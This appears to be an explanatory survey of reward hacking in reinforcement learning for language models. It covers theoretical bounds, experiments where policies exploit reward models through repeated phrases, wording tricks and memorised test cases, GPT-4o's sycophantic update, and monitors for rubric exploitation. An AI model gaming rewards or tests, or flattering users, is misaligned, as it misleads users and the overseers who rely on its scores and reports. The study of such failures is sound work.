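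A reward model's errors on strange answers do no harm until the policy starts to write such answers. Shang and colleagues work out how long this protection lasts in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. Take a set of answers that the reward model misjudges, and let P be the chance that the untrained policy writes one of them. Training on the flawed reward and training on the true reward produce policies that differ by at most ε, as long as

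P ≤ 2ε / (D × e^(10 × B² × T)).

D is the largest error in the reward, B is the length of the longest feature vector that describes an answer, and T is the training time. If D and B are 1 and the allowed difference is 0.05, the limit on the total probability of misjudged answers is 3.7 per cent when T is 0.1, 0.07 per cent when T is 0.5, and less than 0.0005 per cent when T is 1. The limit shrinks exponentially as training continues, which weakens the guarantee. The condition is only sufficient, so a policy that exceeds the limit won't necessarily go wrong.

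According to the same analysis, overrated answers are more dangerous to a reward model than underrated ones, because training makes them more common. If the model underrates an answer, the policy avoids it, and little is lost unless it was one of the best answers. In a chess search, by contrast, underrated positions can do as much harm as overrated ones.

In experiments, long optimisation does produce answers that the reward model overrates. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies and, separately, short stories. The reward models had learned from the preferences of psychologists and readers respectively. Over 200 training steps, both reward scores kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling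 and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. Gao and colleagues had measured the same rise and fall in much older models.

The faults were easy to see on inspection. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. More than 90 per cent of the counselling replies showed at least one of 20 overused patterns the researchers had identified.

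These faults fit the prediction in an unexpected way. The problem is that the policy does the same thing every time. A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, and a reader might reasonably prefer a galactic story to some other story. People who compare two answers to one prompt never see the repetition, so their choices can't discourage it. The missing comparisons are between whole collections of answers, and more pairs of the usual kind would probably not supply them.

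*Reward Under Attack* (2026) found a more extreme failure in process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. During training on mathematics problems, one reward model's score rose above 0.8 while the share of correct answers stayed close to zero. To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so about 43 per cent of the gain depended on wording. The rest can't have reflected much real progress either, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

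The best-known failure in a public product fits the prediction less well. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users. The company changed the model's instructions within days and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

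OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, probably weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so training on them likely made the problem worse.

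People rated the wrong thing highly, and optimisation amplified that real preference. A gap in the data was not the main problem, since the ratings came from the same kind of conversation in which the fault appeared. More ratings of the same kind would have shown the same preference.

OpenAI did not test the update for sycophancy before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

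Stronger optimisation clearly exposes faults in reward models. The location of those faults is less predictable, because a policy can exploit a bias shared by all the comparisons as easily as a gap in what they cover.

### The model's own outputs and deliberately bad examples

The experiment by Razin and colleagues is the cleanest test of whether comparisons of the policy's own answers help, because all five reward models learned from the same prompts. Training only on the policy's answers, rather than only on other models' answers, doubled the variance and raised accuracy on the policy's answers by seven points, but cut accuracy on other answers by 13. Training on a mixture with 75 per cent of the answers from the policy avoided most of this loss. The resulting reward model was nearly as accurate on the policy's answers as the one trained only on them, and ten points more accurate on the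 others. Reward models that were accurate only on other models' answers tended to cause reward hacking.

This experiment replaced data without adding any, so it shows that comparisons of the model's own outputs are more useful than an equal number of outside comparisons. It doesn't show how many extra outside comparisons would make up the difference.

Malik and colleagues found that the reward model's origins also matter. Their policy was an early version of Tulu 3, built on Llama 3.1. Reward models based on Llama Instruct, a different descendant of Llama 3.1, often failed to improve the policy even when they were among the best on the benchmark. Reward models also did much worse when their training prompts came from a different collection than the policy's. The team therefore advises developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own model rather than use the finished reward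 model as it is.

By contrast, the policy's own outputs have no clear advantage for testing a reward model. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy only on answers from the policy they were going to train, the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64, while the correlation with PPO results rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65. The quality of the answers mattered more than which model had written them. The most informative pairs for best-of-n compared a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-quality answers.

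In chess, deliberately bad examples, made by removing a piece from a position, taught the program about blunders, which its search had to reject constantly. A modern language model seldom writes anything so obviously bad, and PPO soon moves it away from the bad answers it does write. So bad examples probably help a reward model only if they resemble the answers it overrates.

Baldo and colleagues tried something close to this. They retrained the reward model on the overused patterns they had found and trained the policy again, but this did not prevent reward hacking. Adding known attacks to KataGo's training had similarly failed to stop new ones. Training on whole conversations with a simulated user did not prevent reward hacking either.

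What worked better was to keep looking for faults while training continued. Every five steps, the researchers' method, Dynalize, gives another language model 32 recent answers with their scores. The language model looks for suspicious patterns among the high-scoring ones and can write a description of one new fault. A smaller model then checks every training answer for the faults on the list, and the policy receives

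reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of faults found.

If an answer scores 2.0 but shows two listed faults, its reward is 1.0. Faults that no longer appear drop off the list. At the end of training, the policy scored 3.80 on the counselling benchmark and 60.5 on the writing benchmark, compared with 3.37 and 54.8 without the penalties. Its reward-model scores were lower than those of the policy trained without penalties, as one would expect if that policy had earned part of its scores by exploiting faults.

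Some of this benefit may come from the language model's judgement of what is bad, which adds knowledge the reward model lacked. The method also does not fully remove the most common faults. But the result supports the idea behind Gao and colleagues' untested formula, that corrections gathered throughout training help more than those gathered once.

Reward models also benefit from learning the reasons for a choice. Samuel regretted in 1980 that his checkers program had learned which moves experts chose but not why. Lai and colleagues used the same comparisons to train some reward models only to reach the right verdict and others to reach it for the right reasons. Language models trained with the second group scored about two points higher on average across eight benchmarks, 59.7 against 57.6 for the smaller reward model and 61.7 against 59.4 for the larger. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reasons,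 so the gain may partly reflect a stronger model's knowledge.

None of these experiments tests bad examples against an equal number of additional ordinary comparisons, as Wirth and Fürnkranz in effect did in chess, so that part of the prediction remains untested. There is good evidence that a reward model should learn from the policy's own outputs, though preferably not from them alone.

### Checkable outcomes

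Reward models are poor at recognising correct answers. Frick and colleagues gave them pairs of answers from the same language model, one right and one wrong, in five areas including mathematics and programming. The best reward model averaged 69 per cent, where guessing would score 50. InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the working program only 44 per cent of the time, yet the language model trained with it was the third most popular of the nine compared on Chatbot Arena. Pleasing people and being correct are partly separate goals, so a developer who wants correct programs has good reason to test them by running them.

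According to Baldo and colleagues, verifiable rewards are now standard in reinforcement learning for language models, in place of reward models fitted to human preferences. A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code through a set of tests. Developers can train models on such rewards for much longer, and some now use at least as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the initial training on text. Chess programmers made the same shift once they could use game results on a large scale.

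The comparison with chess is not exact, however, because winning is the whole aim of a chess game, while passing a test is only evidence that a program works. If the tests for a sorting program use just three lists, a program that has stored the three sorted lists will pass even if it can't sort. Shang and colleagues point out that tests of code are always incomplete, and that checks in mathematics usually ignore the steps of an argument and sometimes misread the final answer.

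Rewarding only the final answer can therefore encourage bad reasoning. Lai and colleagues measured this when they trained reward models to match human verdicts, a task that can also be checked. The larger model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of its correct verdicts that rested on unsound reasons rose from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. The same thing happened on the two other benchmarks. The smaller model's share changed only slightly.

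Developers also have to decide whether a partly correct answer deserves a reward. Suppose a task has two requirements, and the policy initially meets only the easy one in 40 per cent of its answers and both in 1 per cent. In a simple model of training, the push towards an answer is its probability times its lead over the average reward:

| Reward for meeting only the easy requirement | Average reward | Push towards meeting only the easy one | Push towards meeting both |
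|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.40 × 0.29 = 0.116 | 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.008 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 × −0.01 = −0.004 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.010 |

With partial credit, the policy moves towards half-correct answers about 15 times as strongly as towards fully correct ones, and it can get stuck there. Shang and colleagues saw this when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but it learned both when rewarded only for complete success. If the two were about equally hard, either reward worked. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, presumably because a policy that never succeeds completely has nothing to learn from.

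A correctness check also can't distinguish a clear solution from a clumsy one. *PAPO* (2026) describes how adding a quality score to address this can backfire. When all the answers to a problem were wrong, a long one that received some credit for quality scored above the group's average, so training reinforced it. Answers grew longer, and then accuracy collapsed. The fix was to compare correctness across all answers but quality only among the correct ones.

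Counselling, fiction and most advice have no such check. For these tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of written criteria that a language model applies to each answer. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but Baldo and colleagues object that it rewards only what its writers thought to include. They also cite research in which psychiatrists using the same rubric agreed poorly in their ratings of language models' answers.

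Policies can exploit rubrics as well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a known bias to the judges' scores and tests whether automated monitors can detect when a policy starts to exploit it. The monitors are given the policy's answers and, in some versions, the biased score, but never the unbiased one. Developers are in much the same position when they have no unbiased score to check against.

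Preference reward models remain in use for open-ended tasks, often alongside other signals, because they can capture qualities that are hard to write down.
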